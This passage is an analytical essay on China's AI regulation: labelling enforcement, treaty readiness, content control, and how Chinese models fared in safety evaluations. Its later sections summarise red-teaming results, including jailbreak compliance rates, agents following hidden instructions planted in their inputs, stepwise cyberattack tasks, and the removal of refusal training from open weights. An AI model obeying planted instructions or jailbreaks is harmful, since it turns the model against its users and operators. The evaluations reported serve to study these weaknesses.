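In April the CAC acted against three ByteDance products: the video editor CapCut (Jianying in China), the character app Catbox and the image and video generator Dreamina. Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, attributed the case to recent inspections. Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of the penalties, but Xinhua reported in *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) that the individuals responsible were also punished. ByteDance is one of China's largest technology companies, so the case is decent evidence that enforcement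 is not limited to small accounts.

The duties have kept growing. In May the CAC extended a 12-company pilot to all platforms, requiring a label before anyone publishes a short video, according to MLex's *China orders mandatory AI, content labels for short videos across platforms* (2026). By July platforms had removed about 241,000 videos and corrected or added labels 1.275 million times, according to the CAC. The drive also covered staged fiction, such as actors posing as destitute delivery riders, so the figures are a poor measure of AI content alone. Since September, AI-made micro-dramas have had to carry a notice in every episode, according to HKCNA's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026).

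OCPL's account, based on platform documents, other research and Qian's informal checks, is less favorable. In early June, after another campaign had begun, Qian still found many obviously AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and the social platform Rednote. Dreamina watermarks output for free users and gives paying subscribers unmarked output. Shops on Taobao sell label removal, and users can remove metadata for free by taking a screenshot.

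Platforms also mislabel human work as AI output. Rednote and Weibo users complain that this has happened to their own writing, and some digital artists livestream themselves drawing to prove that they did the work. Detection software is a poor substitute for metadata. Commercial detectors that scored 91% on wholly AI-generated images scored only 55% on real images that AI had partly altered.

It is unclear how thoroughly a platform must check for AI content. OCPL writes that platforms must actively detect it, whereas Yu says the system does not require detection. The text of the measures is closer to Yu's account. A platform must check the metadata and add a label if it detects traces of AI generation, but no provision sets a minimum detection rate. Regulators can punish a conspicuous failure, but they have no agreed measure of how much failure is acceptable.

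Voluntary labelling outside China has not clearly done better. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that studies digital deception, published its second audit of AI labels on social media, which found some progress since the first, in October. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made by OpenAI's models, but significant gaps remained on many platforms. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of Chinese platforms, so it is hard to say how much difference the legal duty makes.

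### Labelling as a common international rule

Labelling looks like the easiest AI issue for governments to agree on. Jia and Wang (2026), in *Governing AI before it governs us*, an opinion article in *China Daily*, propose that global cooperation start with technical safety standards, such as uniform labelling of AI-generated images and videos. Yu also wants to promote an international consensus and share China's experience of labelling. Other governments are also introducing labelling rules. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) mentions a French bill and a Romanian draft, and Indicator lists rules approved or about to take effect in California, India, South Korea and Vietnam.

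The European Union's version is Article 50 of its AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect that it is artificial. Those who use AI to make deepfakes, or to write published text that informs the public on matters of public interest, must disclose this, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) says the law requires labels on all AI-generated or modified content, but this overstates the duty to tell viewers.

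C2PA is a technical standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, that companies such as OpenAI and Google have adopted voluntarily. It attaches a cryptographically signed record of origin to a file, so that software can detect later changes to the record. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) explains that the specification can combine this record with watermarks and with digital fingerprints, which identify a file by its content. The signature protects against forgery but not removal, and social media platforms often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy. China's labels have the same weakness, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still considers such marks useful for studying how AI content spreads.

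A workable common rule for a treaty would require every company that offers an AI generator to embed a machine-readable mark that identifies the content as AI output and names the service that made it. China already requires this, and the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice on labelling encourages metadata that names the system, the provider and the time of generation, according to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026). A common rule could also close a gap that no country can close alone. ByteDance's overseas video service, Seedance 2.0, leaves out the visible watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN and post the results at home.

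The Chinese standard prescribes its own metadata field with a fixed set of entries, whereas C2PA attaches a signed record, so software written to read one will not automatically read the other. Engineers could probably solve this, since one file can hold several kinds of metadata. Signatures would be harder, because governments would have to agree on whose certificates to trust. Without a signature, anyone with a metadata editor can enter a false producer name in the Chinese field.

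The larger obstacle is that China's rules link AI-generated content to individual users. Article 50 requires evidence that AI made something, not a record of who typed the prompt, and a C2PA record can identify a tool without identifying a person. In China, the item number, logs and identity check together identify an individual, and the measures also direct companies to share label information to help combat crime. The same records would identify a fraudster or someone who made a satirical video of a political leader. European governments would be unlikely to accept real-name checks as part of a common rule. They could leave that part to each country's domestic law, but would then need to settle whether one government may ask another country's companies to identify the user linked to an item number.

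Even a good agreement on labels would reveal little about frontier safety. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) discusses unlabelled output as a risk because it can confuse users. It lists help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that tries to seize control from humans, under other headings. A label describes a file that a model has already produced, so labelling instructions for making a nerve agent as AI-generated would not make them any safer.

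Compliance with a labelling treaty would also be far easier to check than compliance with a limit on dangerous models. Any government can download public videos and look for the agreed mark, whereas checking a limit on models would require someone to test systems that a company has not released. Because China already imposes labelling on its own industry, a labelling treaty would require almost nothing new of it, so its signature would be weak evidence that it would accept a more demanding limit. Jia and Wang argue, plausibly, that cooperation on technical standards can build trust for harder problems. But the officials who would get to know one another through work on labels specialise in online content and metadata, and a treaty on frontier models would need people who can test for weapons capabilities.

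## The view that China's early, centralised rules make it readier to commit

The argument applies to more than labelling. A government that already makes its companies report, submit to tests and label their output has less to set up when other governments propose a treaty with similar requirements. Madeline Carr, who studies the international politics of cybersecurity, set out much of the basis for this view in September 2026.

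### Carr's case against leaving China until last

Carr was responding to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, who wants governments to slow the development of the most powerful models. Amodei's plan starts with independent evaluators inside AI companies, followed by regulation, coordination among democratic governments, and finally agreements with China on testing, dangerous uses and the pace of development. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, objects that this makes China "the difficult final participant" in a system that the United States and its allies must first create. The summary in Eco-Business' republication of the article states more broadly that global governance need not begin with rules developed by the United States and its allies.

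Carr cites the sequence of Chinese rules since 2022 to argue that China already has the evaluation, risk classification, filing and government oversight that Americans now present as urgent aspirations. Carr concedes that a Chinese security assessment differs from Amodei's embedded evaluators but holds that it performs some of the same functions. That seems fair at the point of release, since under both arrangements someone outside the company questions the model before the public can use it. But Amodei's evaluators would be independent and would work inside the companies, whereas Chinese reviewers answer to the state and usually see a service shortly before launch.

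Carr's article is less persuasive on the most serious dangers. It cites the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the CAC published in September 2026, and supports the citation with a quotation from Sheehan and Singer (2025). Their paper, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describes China as trying to advance frontier safety "without the need for heavy handed regulatory interventions". It appeared eleven months before the third version, so the quotation can only refer to an earlier text. The quotation also describes guidance that companies are free to ignore, which is evidence that officials are concerned but not that they have practice in enforcing anything.

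By Carr's reasoning, negotiators could start with duties that Chinese regulators already have experience of, such as filing and testing, instead of settling a text among allies and presenting it to Beijing at the end. Carr does not want other countries to copy China's rules, because their institutions and priorities differ from China's.

### What officials and companies learned from each rule

Carr's list shows that the rules exist, and Sheehan explains how making them might have prepared China for harder tasks. In the 2023 paper he calls the algorithm registry "regulatory scaffolding", a standard tool that ministries can put into each new rule and refine. Even in 2022, the CAC had earlier registers to build on. The office that became the industry ministry had long kept one for websites, and the CAC had run one for blockchains since 2019.

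Officials were poorly prepared at first. Sheehan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of a meeting about algorithms at which CAC staff "displayed little understanding of the technical details", so ByteDance's representatives had to use metaphors and simplified language. Companies were confused too. The first published batch of filings, in August 2022, ranged from search filters to apps that recommended parenting tips, and some companies had to file more than five times for a single app. By the end of that year the CAC had added a separate track for technical supporters. In October 2023, a standards body published draft pass marks for chatbots.

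Sheehan thinks the awkward early meetings were probably necessary, because they showed regulators what they did not know and whom they needed to hire. His evidence shows that the CAC's demands became more exact within about two years, but nobody has published a measure of how well its reviewers understand the models they test.

There is better evidence that companies respond to the rules. The recommendation rules' protections for delivery riders are vaguely worded, but in July 2022 an engineering manager at one platform told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan, one of the two dominant platforms, wrote in its registry entry that its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. Public anger and criticism in state media were also pushing the companies to change, so the rules were only part of the reason. Sheehan leaves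 open whether riders' conditions improved.

The CAC is still adding rules. Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) describes a draft on AI companions, personalised assistants and other chatbots that behave like people. Chinese scholars have made the domestic half of the argument themselves, telling Sheehan in 2023 that they expected a national AI law to build on the existing rules. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences also wrote a model law, which, according to Sun and Zeng in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, does not appear to be limited to services offered to the public. But the national law, for which the State Council announced preparations in June 2023, has yet to appear, and the existing rules have so far served as a basis only for more departmental rules.

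One detail in Sheehan's account supports Carr's view. Chinese officials hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act when they began this work, but the Act progressed so slowly that they had to go ahead without it. They still borrowed where they could, and one expert whom the CAC consulted pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. Chinese regulators therefore have practice both in writing rules without a foreign model and in adapting foreign ideas, and a treaty would require some of each.

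### From domestic rules to an international promise

On this view, China is readier to commit because its officials already have experience reviewing models, having done so for well over a thousand services. If a treaty required another kind of test, they could add it to the existing review.

Chinese developers are used to giving regulators test accounts, answering repeated questions and waiting for approval before a release. They would probably object to a new test much less than companies that have never needed a government's consent to launch.

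The CAC can also make rules quickly. Each of the four sets took less than a year from published draft to entry into force, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* attributes this kind of speed to a government "free from the burden of compromise", which can settle its internal differences quickly and in secret.

Finally, China has no independent legislature that is likely to block a treaty the leadership wants. An American president needs two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so other governments know that a signature may not lead to ratification. In China the Party leadership considers an important treaty before it reaches the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, so a signature is a much better guide to ratification.

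The claim that China regulates quickly needs qualifying. The CAC drafts quickly, but the alarm over Toutiao came about four years before the first draft of the recommendation rules, and Sheehan describes the deep synthesis rules as taking years to develop. The compromises that China avoids, according to the Asia Society paper, mostly took place before publication. The pace also varies with the political mood. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC did not rush to issue more binding rules after those on generative AI, and instead kept its influence through the technical committee TC260.

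The first three of the four steps concern China's ability to carry out a commitment, and the fourth concerns how reliably a decision at the top becomes law. None of them gives the leadership a reason to want a treaty, so the argument is strongest as the claim that, if Beijing decided to accept a limit, it could probably put it into effect faster than most governments.

Supporters of this view can point to Article 6 of the generative AI measures as a sign of interest. It encourages "participation in the development of international rules related to generative AI", in the translation published by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. The surrounding passage promotes independent innovation in algorithms, chips and software, and calls for international cooperation on an "equal and mutually beneficial basis". Sun and Zeng count Article 6 among three pro-business provisions in the final text.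 The article imposes no obligations, and helping to write rules is different from accepting them. Still, Chinese officials can cite it when they ask to take part in writing international rules.

In 2023 Sheehan thought that the people who wrote these rules saw international leadership as a "nice-to-have". He argued that if they had wanted to impress the world, they would hardly have started with recommendation algorithms, which barely figure in global debates. The regulation on those algorithms does not even contain the term "artificial intelligence". This does little to weaken the argument about capacity, since a registry built to control news feeds can still serve another purpose. China's interest in international leadership has also clearly grown since then. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), a magazine feature on that July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai,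 describes the leaders of Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Thailand arriving to discuss AI safety while Washington pursued dominance.

### Rivalry between agencies

The CAC reviews chatbots, but the foreign ministry would negotiate a treaty, and other ministries handle industrial policy. When the United Nations discussed AI on 5 May 2026, a vice minister of science and technology championed China's role, according to *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026). CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, also grew up outside the filing system. An internationally connected group of policy experts developed it so that China could take part in global talks on frontier risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Experience of testing and experience of foreign counterparts therefore mostly belong to different people, who work in competing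 bodies. Sheehan quotes a description of China's ministries as "fractious and highly competitive".

Proponents of this view reply that the CAC has found a way to manage the rivalry between ministries. As Sheehan reconstructs it, the agency brings its issues to the Party's Central Committee, drafts the rule itself with help from experts attached to other ministries, and then brings those ministries in as co-signatories. Co-signing gives them a stake in the rule, and they help enforce it. A treaty would in any case go to the State Council and the Party leadership, which can overrule any ministry.

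This reply is sound in theory, but the method's successes have been within the CAC's own remit. Other ministries had little reason to fight over lists of trending topics. They had more reason to care about generative AI, and The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) describes them as wanting a say in the rules. The final version of the generative AI rules, which they signed with the CAC, added the law on scientific and technological progress to its legal basis. Sun and Zeng conclude that the CAC became less prominent and that other bodies were responsible for promoting AI. A limit on the most capable models would fall hardest on the industry those ministries promote, so they would probably resist it more than they resisted the chatbot rules.

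Centralisation also has limits below the national level. Wu (2025), writing in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, argues that local governments have been pivotal in carrying out and experimenting with AI policy in China, and that technology companies increasingly act as co-regulators. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives an almost opposite account of the companies, describing them as effectively subordinated to the state's objectives.

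Tencent's research institute proposed the term "deep synthesis" in May 2020 as a gentler name for deepfakes, and no state media outlet had used it before. The CAC adopted the term in its January 2022 draft but defined it to cover much more than face-swapping, and Tencent may not have wanted so wide a definition. Companies can influence a rule while officials are still considering it, but they have much less influence afterwards. For a treaty, that would put their main chance to influence the terms before signature.

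### The retreat of 2023

The speed with which the CAC changed its rules in 2023 is less reassuring. It closed the consultation on its April draft of the generative AI measures on 10 May, and by 23 May it had approved a very different text. Companies such as Baidu, SenseTime and Xiaomi had given their views, and Sun and Zeng attribute much of the change to comments from industry and lawyers. *Comparative Analysis of China's New Generative AI Regulations*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, adds that the drafters deleted a requirement that all model output be true and accurate.

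| Subject | April draft | Final measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Provider guarantees that it is true and accurate | Provider takes effective measures to improve it |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Provider works to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Illegal output | Provider prevents a repeat within three months | Provider stops and removes it, with no three-month deadline |
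| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
| Penalties of its own | Suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension |
| Models not offered to the public | No exemption | Exempt, including research and development |

*China's censors back down on generative AI*, from the German research institute MERICS, ranks the measures among the most heavily amended in the CAC's history. It attributes the retreat to geopolitics. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Chinese developers were trying to catch up with OpenAI, and the CAC's security-first approach now conflicted with that national ambition. If regulators gave way in 2023 because of a race with the United States, a foreign government has reason to wonder whether they would keep to a treaty if the race became closer.

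Defenders read the episode differently. A Taipei Times (2024) column praises the regulators for showing balance and signalling that they would work with industry while keeping supervision. This view has some merit, because supervision did not weaken after the text did. The final version also covered foreign services available to people in China and let the CAC have them blocked. By early September 2023, eleven companies had completed filing and received approval to offer their services. The draft pass marks followed a month later and survive almost unchanged in today's standard. A company in 2024 arguably faced stricter control in practice than the April draft had described.

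The controls that came back, however, were tests of what public chatbots say. Models that a company does not offer to the public are still exempt. Under pressure from competition, the CAC kept its control over public opinion but gave up its claim to regulate development, which a commitment on frontier models would have to cover. This seems to be the strongest evidence against the view that the existing rules have laid the groundwork for binding international commitments.

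A treaty might make such a retreat harder. The CAC could rewrite its own draft in thirteen days, but China would need the other parties' agreement to change a treaty duty, or would have to withdraw openly. A treaty gives less protection if officials keep the text but stop applying it.

### Whether others could hold China to its word

The ease with which China binds its companies may count against it as a treaty partner. Sheehan describes a crude version of this worry, that the rules mean nothing because the Party can disregard them whenever it likes. He grants that the worry has a real basis but thinks it overlooks how much the rules change what companies build. That is a convincing answer about domestic regulation, but a treaty binds the state. Sheehan notes in his 2024 paper that the rules protect Chinese citizens from companies and not from the party-state. Although China's regulators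 have years of practice enforcing rules on others, the AI rules have given the state almost no practice at following rules itself.

The review's informality adds to the problem. The CAC began withholding approval from chatbots without any change to the written filing rules, and it could stop the same way. A foreign government comparing the written rules from year to year would see no difference. In a country with independent courts, a political opposition and a free press, someone would often expose such a change or sue over it.

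One answer is that China's reliability should be judged against that of the United States. CERRE calls Chinese policy consistent since the national AI plan of 2017 and describes a significant shift in American federal policy under the Trump administration. The American radio station KEDM (2026) reported that the same administration came in promising a hands-off approach and has since begun to vet the most advanced models for cybersecurity risks. A country that cannot be sure what Washington will want in four years may not see Beijing as the riskier partner. But the constant in Chinese policy has been the drive to develop AI and spread it through the economy, which would conflict with a limit on AI.

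A better answer accepts that other governments may not trust China. Rivals seldom base arms agreements on trust, and whether they could rely on China would depend on what they could check. The state's power over its companies would be of some use to them. If a Chinese developer broke an agreed limit, Beijing could not plausibly claim that it was unable to stop the company, and other governments could hold the state responsible.

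## The view that the rules control content and not frontier risks

Other governments could hold Beijing to a limit only if someone in China checked that companies complied, and critics argue that Chinese regulators check for the wrong dangers. They say the CAC has an efficient system for controlling what chatbots say about politics, but that this system would do little to stop a model from helping someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen.

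In the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville argues that China's AI rules control content and not frontier risks. Colville was responding to Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who saw Chinese ideas of AI safety as moving closer to Western ones. Colville grants that the Chinese standards include some protection for users but says they put the regime's political security first.

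*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that China has many AI rules but has aimed few of them at frontier AI. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former official who led AI diplomacy at the US State Department, makes a harsher argument, that Chinese models have weak safeguards and reflect the Party's positions on history and territory. The author also wants Washington to "degrade" China's AI developers, so the article's choice of evidence is probably one-sided.

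### Who has to file, and what the tests cover

The filing requirement does not depend on what a model can do. A developer must file for a modest model in a popular discussion app, but not for a model able to break into corporate networks if only the developer's own staff use it.

An unreleased model can do harm if someone steals it, an employee misuses it or it acts outside the company's control. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly worried that internal models are becoming too powerful to launch safely, according to the Newsday edition of a column by Thorbecke (2026), *The AI arms race has a new front*. Chinese police could presumably act against a company whose internal model caused damage, but they would not have learned beforehand from the filing system that the model existed.

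Critics slightly overstate how much the tests focus on politics. The security standard's minimums for the main question bank total 400 questions on "core socialist values", 450 on discrimination and 280 on everything else, so politics makes up only about a third, though it has a larger place in the banks of questions that a model should refuse or answer. The more serious complaint is that no part of the standard measures whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

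Colville also describes sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard and partly written by a body that played a key role in drafting it. In these samples, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, and academic research or public art can count as terrorism. Companies do not have to use the questions, but they are a useful guide to how people close to the drafting understood the categories.

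### A comparison with laws for frontier developers

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, and the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are examples of rules that start from severe harm. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU duties began to apply in August 2025, alongside a voluntary code of practice. In the table, "operations" are the calculations a developer uses to train a model.

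| | California's SB 53 | EU general-purpose model duties | China's AI rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ training operations; fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | General-purpose model; extra duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Public service that can influence opinion or mobilise society |
| Severe harm | Large developers assess catastrophic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Developers evaluate and reduce systemic risks | No required test |
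| Official test before release | None | None required | Yes, in practice |
| Models used only inside the company | Large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments | Mostly outside the duties | Exempt |
| Incidents | Report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | Report serious incidents to regulators | Report illegal content |

The comparison supports the critics in every row except the one on official tests. Under SB 53, a company assesses its own model, publishes its safety framework and decides whether to release the model. California has no procedure for blocking the release of a model that fails a test. A treaty requiring governments to examine models before release would therefore involve a step that China already takes and California does not, though Chinese officials would have to look for different things.

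The American and European triggers also have weaknesses, because the computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. Caputo argued in early 2025 that developers were finding other ways to improve their models and that fixed thresholds would miss some of those improvements. A later example is GLM-5.3, which the Beijing company Z.ai made by further training an earlier model, GLM-5.2. In Z.ai's own tests, the score on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

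Z.ai would also fall below California's revenue threshold, since its 2025 revenue was $105 million, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report from CAISI, the US government's AI testing body. If China copied SB 53 word for word, the maker of one of its most capable hacking models would be exempt from the fuller duties. The EU handles this better, because the European Commission can decide that a model has high-impact capabilities regardless of its training compute.

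Some Chinese scholars have proposed similar duties. Caputo notes that the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' model law, which is still a proposal, included a "negative list" of models that would need government permission before deployment, along with extra reporting requirements for frontier developers.

The LessWrong essay *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that American leaders will not take China's appeals for cooperation on AI safety seriously while Chinese companies have worse safety practices than their American rivals, and that a binding Chinese law at least as strong as SB 53 would change this. The argument about credibility seems right, mostly because SB 53 requires companies to publish documents that foreigners can read. China's system is much less open. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) concludes that central control limits public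 transparency and outside oversight.

### Political answers

There is decent evidence that Chinese models repeat official positions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body that assessed GLM-5.2, asked Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, a set of political questions and measured how many of the Party's talking points its answers matched. In December 2025 CAISI reported a match of about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very little in Spanish or Arabic. The Chinese-language score was about the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published earlier by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as American models did.

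Colville asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 gave stock answers about the government's work for all ethnic groups and named no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some, along with government-sponsored ones. The test covered too few models and questions to be more than an illustration, but its results point the same way as CAISI's.

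The difference between languages is consistent with regulators testing services for the public in mainland China. It does not prove that filing causes the censorship, because Chinese web text has already been censored before any company trains on it. It is also unclear whether the problem is steadily growing. Just Security says CAISI has found political alignment deepening with every new Chinese model, but Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, only matched a DeepSeek model from that May when tested in Chinese.

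Content control may also unintentionally make models less safe, in ways that a regulator checking only the political content of answers would miss. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts touched on subjects the Party considers sensitive, according to Just Security.

### Requests for dangerous help

The other half of the critics' claim depends on tests in which researchers ask models for help with attacks or weapons and record how often the models comply. CAISI has published the most results, but it has an interest in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented its DeepSeek evaluation as showing that "American AI dominates".

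CAISI's September 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also planted hidden instructions in material that the models read while carrying out tasks as agents. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on leading American models.

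CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026 was more mixed. The model refused most of 30 clearly malicious cybersecurity requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that required it to develop an attack step by step and had no openly malicious framing. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI graded the biology answers on compliance and detail, not correctness, so the result does not show that they would have helped anyone make a weapon.

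SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology tasks it was given, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The difference from CAISI's first result probably comes from the wording of the requests, since GLM-5.2 refuses those that sound criminal and accepts similar work presented as an ordinary technical task. Refusing every such task is not ideal either, because security staff develop attacks to test their own defences.

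Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has less reason than an American agency to make Chinese products look bad. It tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with CAISI in July 2026, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. The model was much less capable than the best American ones. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never achieved the most severe outcome, running its own code on the target, while the strongest American models did so in 20 tasks on average.

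There is some Chinese evidence too. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 had a 200% increase in its rate of harmful output when testers tried to provoke it. Chinese testers may count political content as harmful, so the figure is not directly comparable with CAISI's, but CAICT has no obvious reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of Chinese models.

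Testers with quite different interests therefore agree that the safeguards are weak, but the size of the gap depends partly on what they compared. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so any filters on Z.ai's hosted service did not apply. It tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers encounter. The comparison is fair from the perspective of someone choosing which model to misuse, because that person can download GLM-5.2 too. It is weaker evidence about the hosted service that the CAC reviews.

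### Models that anyone can download

Most leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and change. This matters for regulation because, as UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains, monitoring, filters and bans on abusive users all require control over access, which a developer loses once it publishes the weights. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but CAISI notes that users can remove this training.

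The Chinese filing system also relies on safeguards that belong to a service, such as blocked keywords, monitoring staff and real-name accounts. These don't apply to someone who runs a downloaded copy of a model in another country. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST. Just Security points out that no prohibition can recall the weights once people have them.

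Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows how much currently depends on the company. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai opened the model to customers but held back the weights for two weeks, warning that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It used the time for safety testing with selected security partners. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed that no Chinese lab had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying open weights, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

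Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of that training carry over to copies of the weights that others download. None of the four sets of Chinese rules required the delay or set a standard that the model had to meet before the delay ended. Z.ai published the weights on schedule.

By then Chinese models' cyber capability was no longer far behind that of American models. Anthropic, a competitor, found that GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for its own Claude Mythos Preview, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Anthropic had at first restricted Mythos to selected American organisations. CAISI's broader set of cyber tests put GLM-5.3 about four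 months behind the American frontier.

Export law may close part of the gap. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and restricting exports of technology that finds software vulnerabilities. But the commerce ministry says the proposal would not cover technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, and that remote use through an app or API is not an export. According to EconoTimes, the proposal could cover a private sale to a foreign customer but not the spread of weights already on a public website. It is unclear whether uploading new weights would count as an export.

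Beijing could restrict open releases directly. In *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026), Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, says China might eventually judge the most capable models too dangerous to release openly. Restricting them would hurt China's strategy for competing with the United States, in which open models have been central. A treaty that limited open models would affect Chinese developers more than most American ones, who already keep their best models closed.

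### Company ratings and the 2024 commitments

Companies might do frontier safety work voluntarily even if the law does not require it. The best-known ratings of companies' safety work come from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies, including Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Seven outside reviewers graded them on 37 indicators, largely from public documents and a survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so Z.ai was the only Chinese company that did. The weakest category across the industry was "existential safety", which concerns preparation for catastrophic risks such as loss of control.

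The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) grades eight companies. On existential safety, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a D, while the American companies xAI and Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek each received an F. The index rewards disclosure, so a company that did careful work and published nothing would score badly. Even so, the Chinese companies received the same grade as xAI and Meta, which makes it harder to blame their low grades on Chinese regulation alone.

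In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body within CAICT. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the text closely follows the commitments that developers from several countries made at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

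The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that few Chinese companies had joined the Seoul commitments, though the drafters had approached some of them before the summit. MiniMax and 01.AI signed in February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

Colville reads the Chinese commitments as an extension of content control. Ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the security standard, so Colville thinks they probably understood "safety" in the sense used in the standard, with political concerns first. The suspicion is reasonable, but the overlap is weak evidence for it. Any drafting group for a Chinese AI standard would include most of the large developers, and a company can use "safety" to mean different things in different documents.

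The companies' conduct since then matters more. A reader who commented on the article in AI Frontiers wrote that DeepSeek and other large companies had disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the commitments. The reader added that a supposed "second round" was the alliance's plan for future work, which was why no company had signed it. The disclosures are the companies' own accounts. A year later, Just Security complained that Chinese developers did not test their models rigorously or publish extensive documentation. That is too sweeping, since Z.ai published cyber scores for GLM-5.3 only days later, but CAISI had found that Z.ai reported no results on safeguards for GLM-5.2.

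### Whether the same reviewers could test for severe harm

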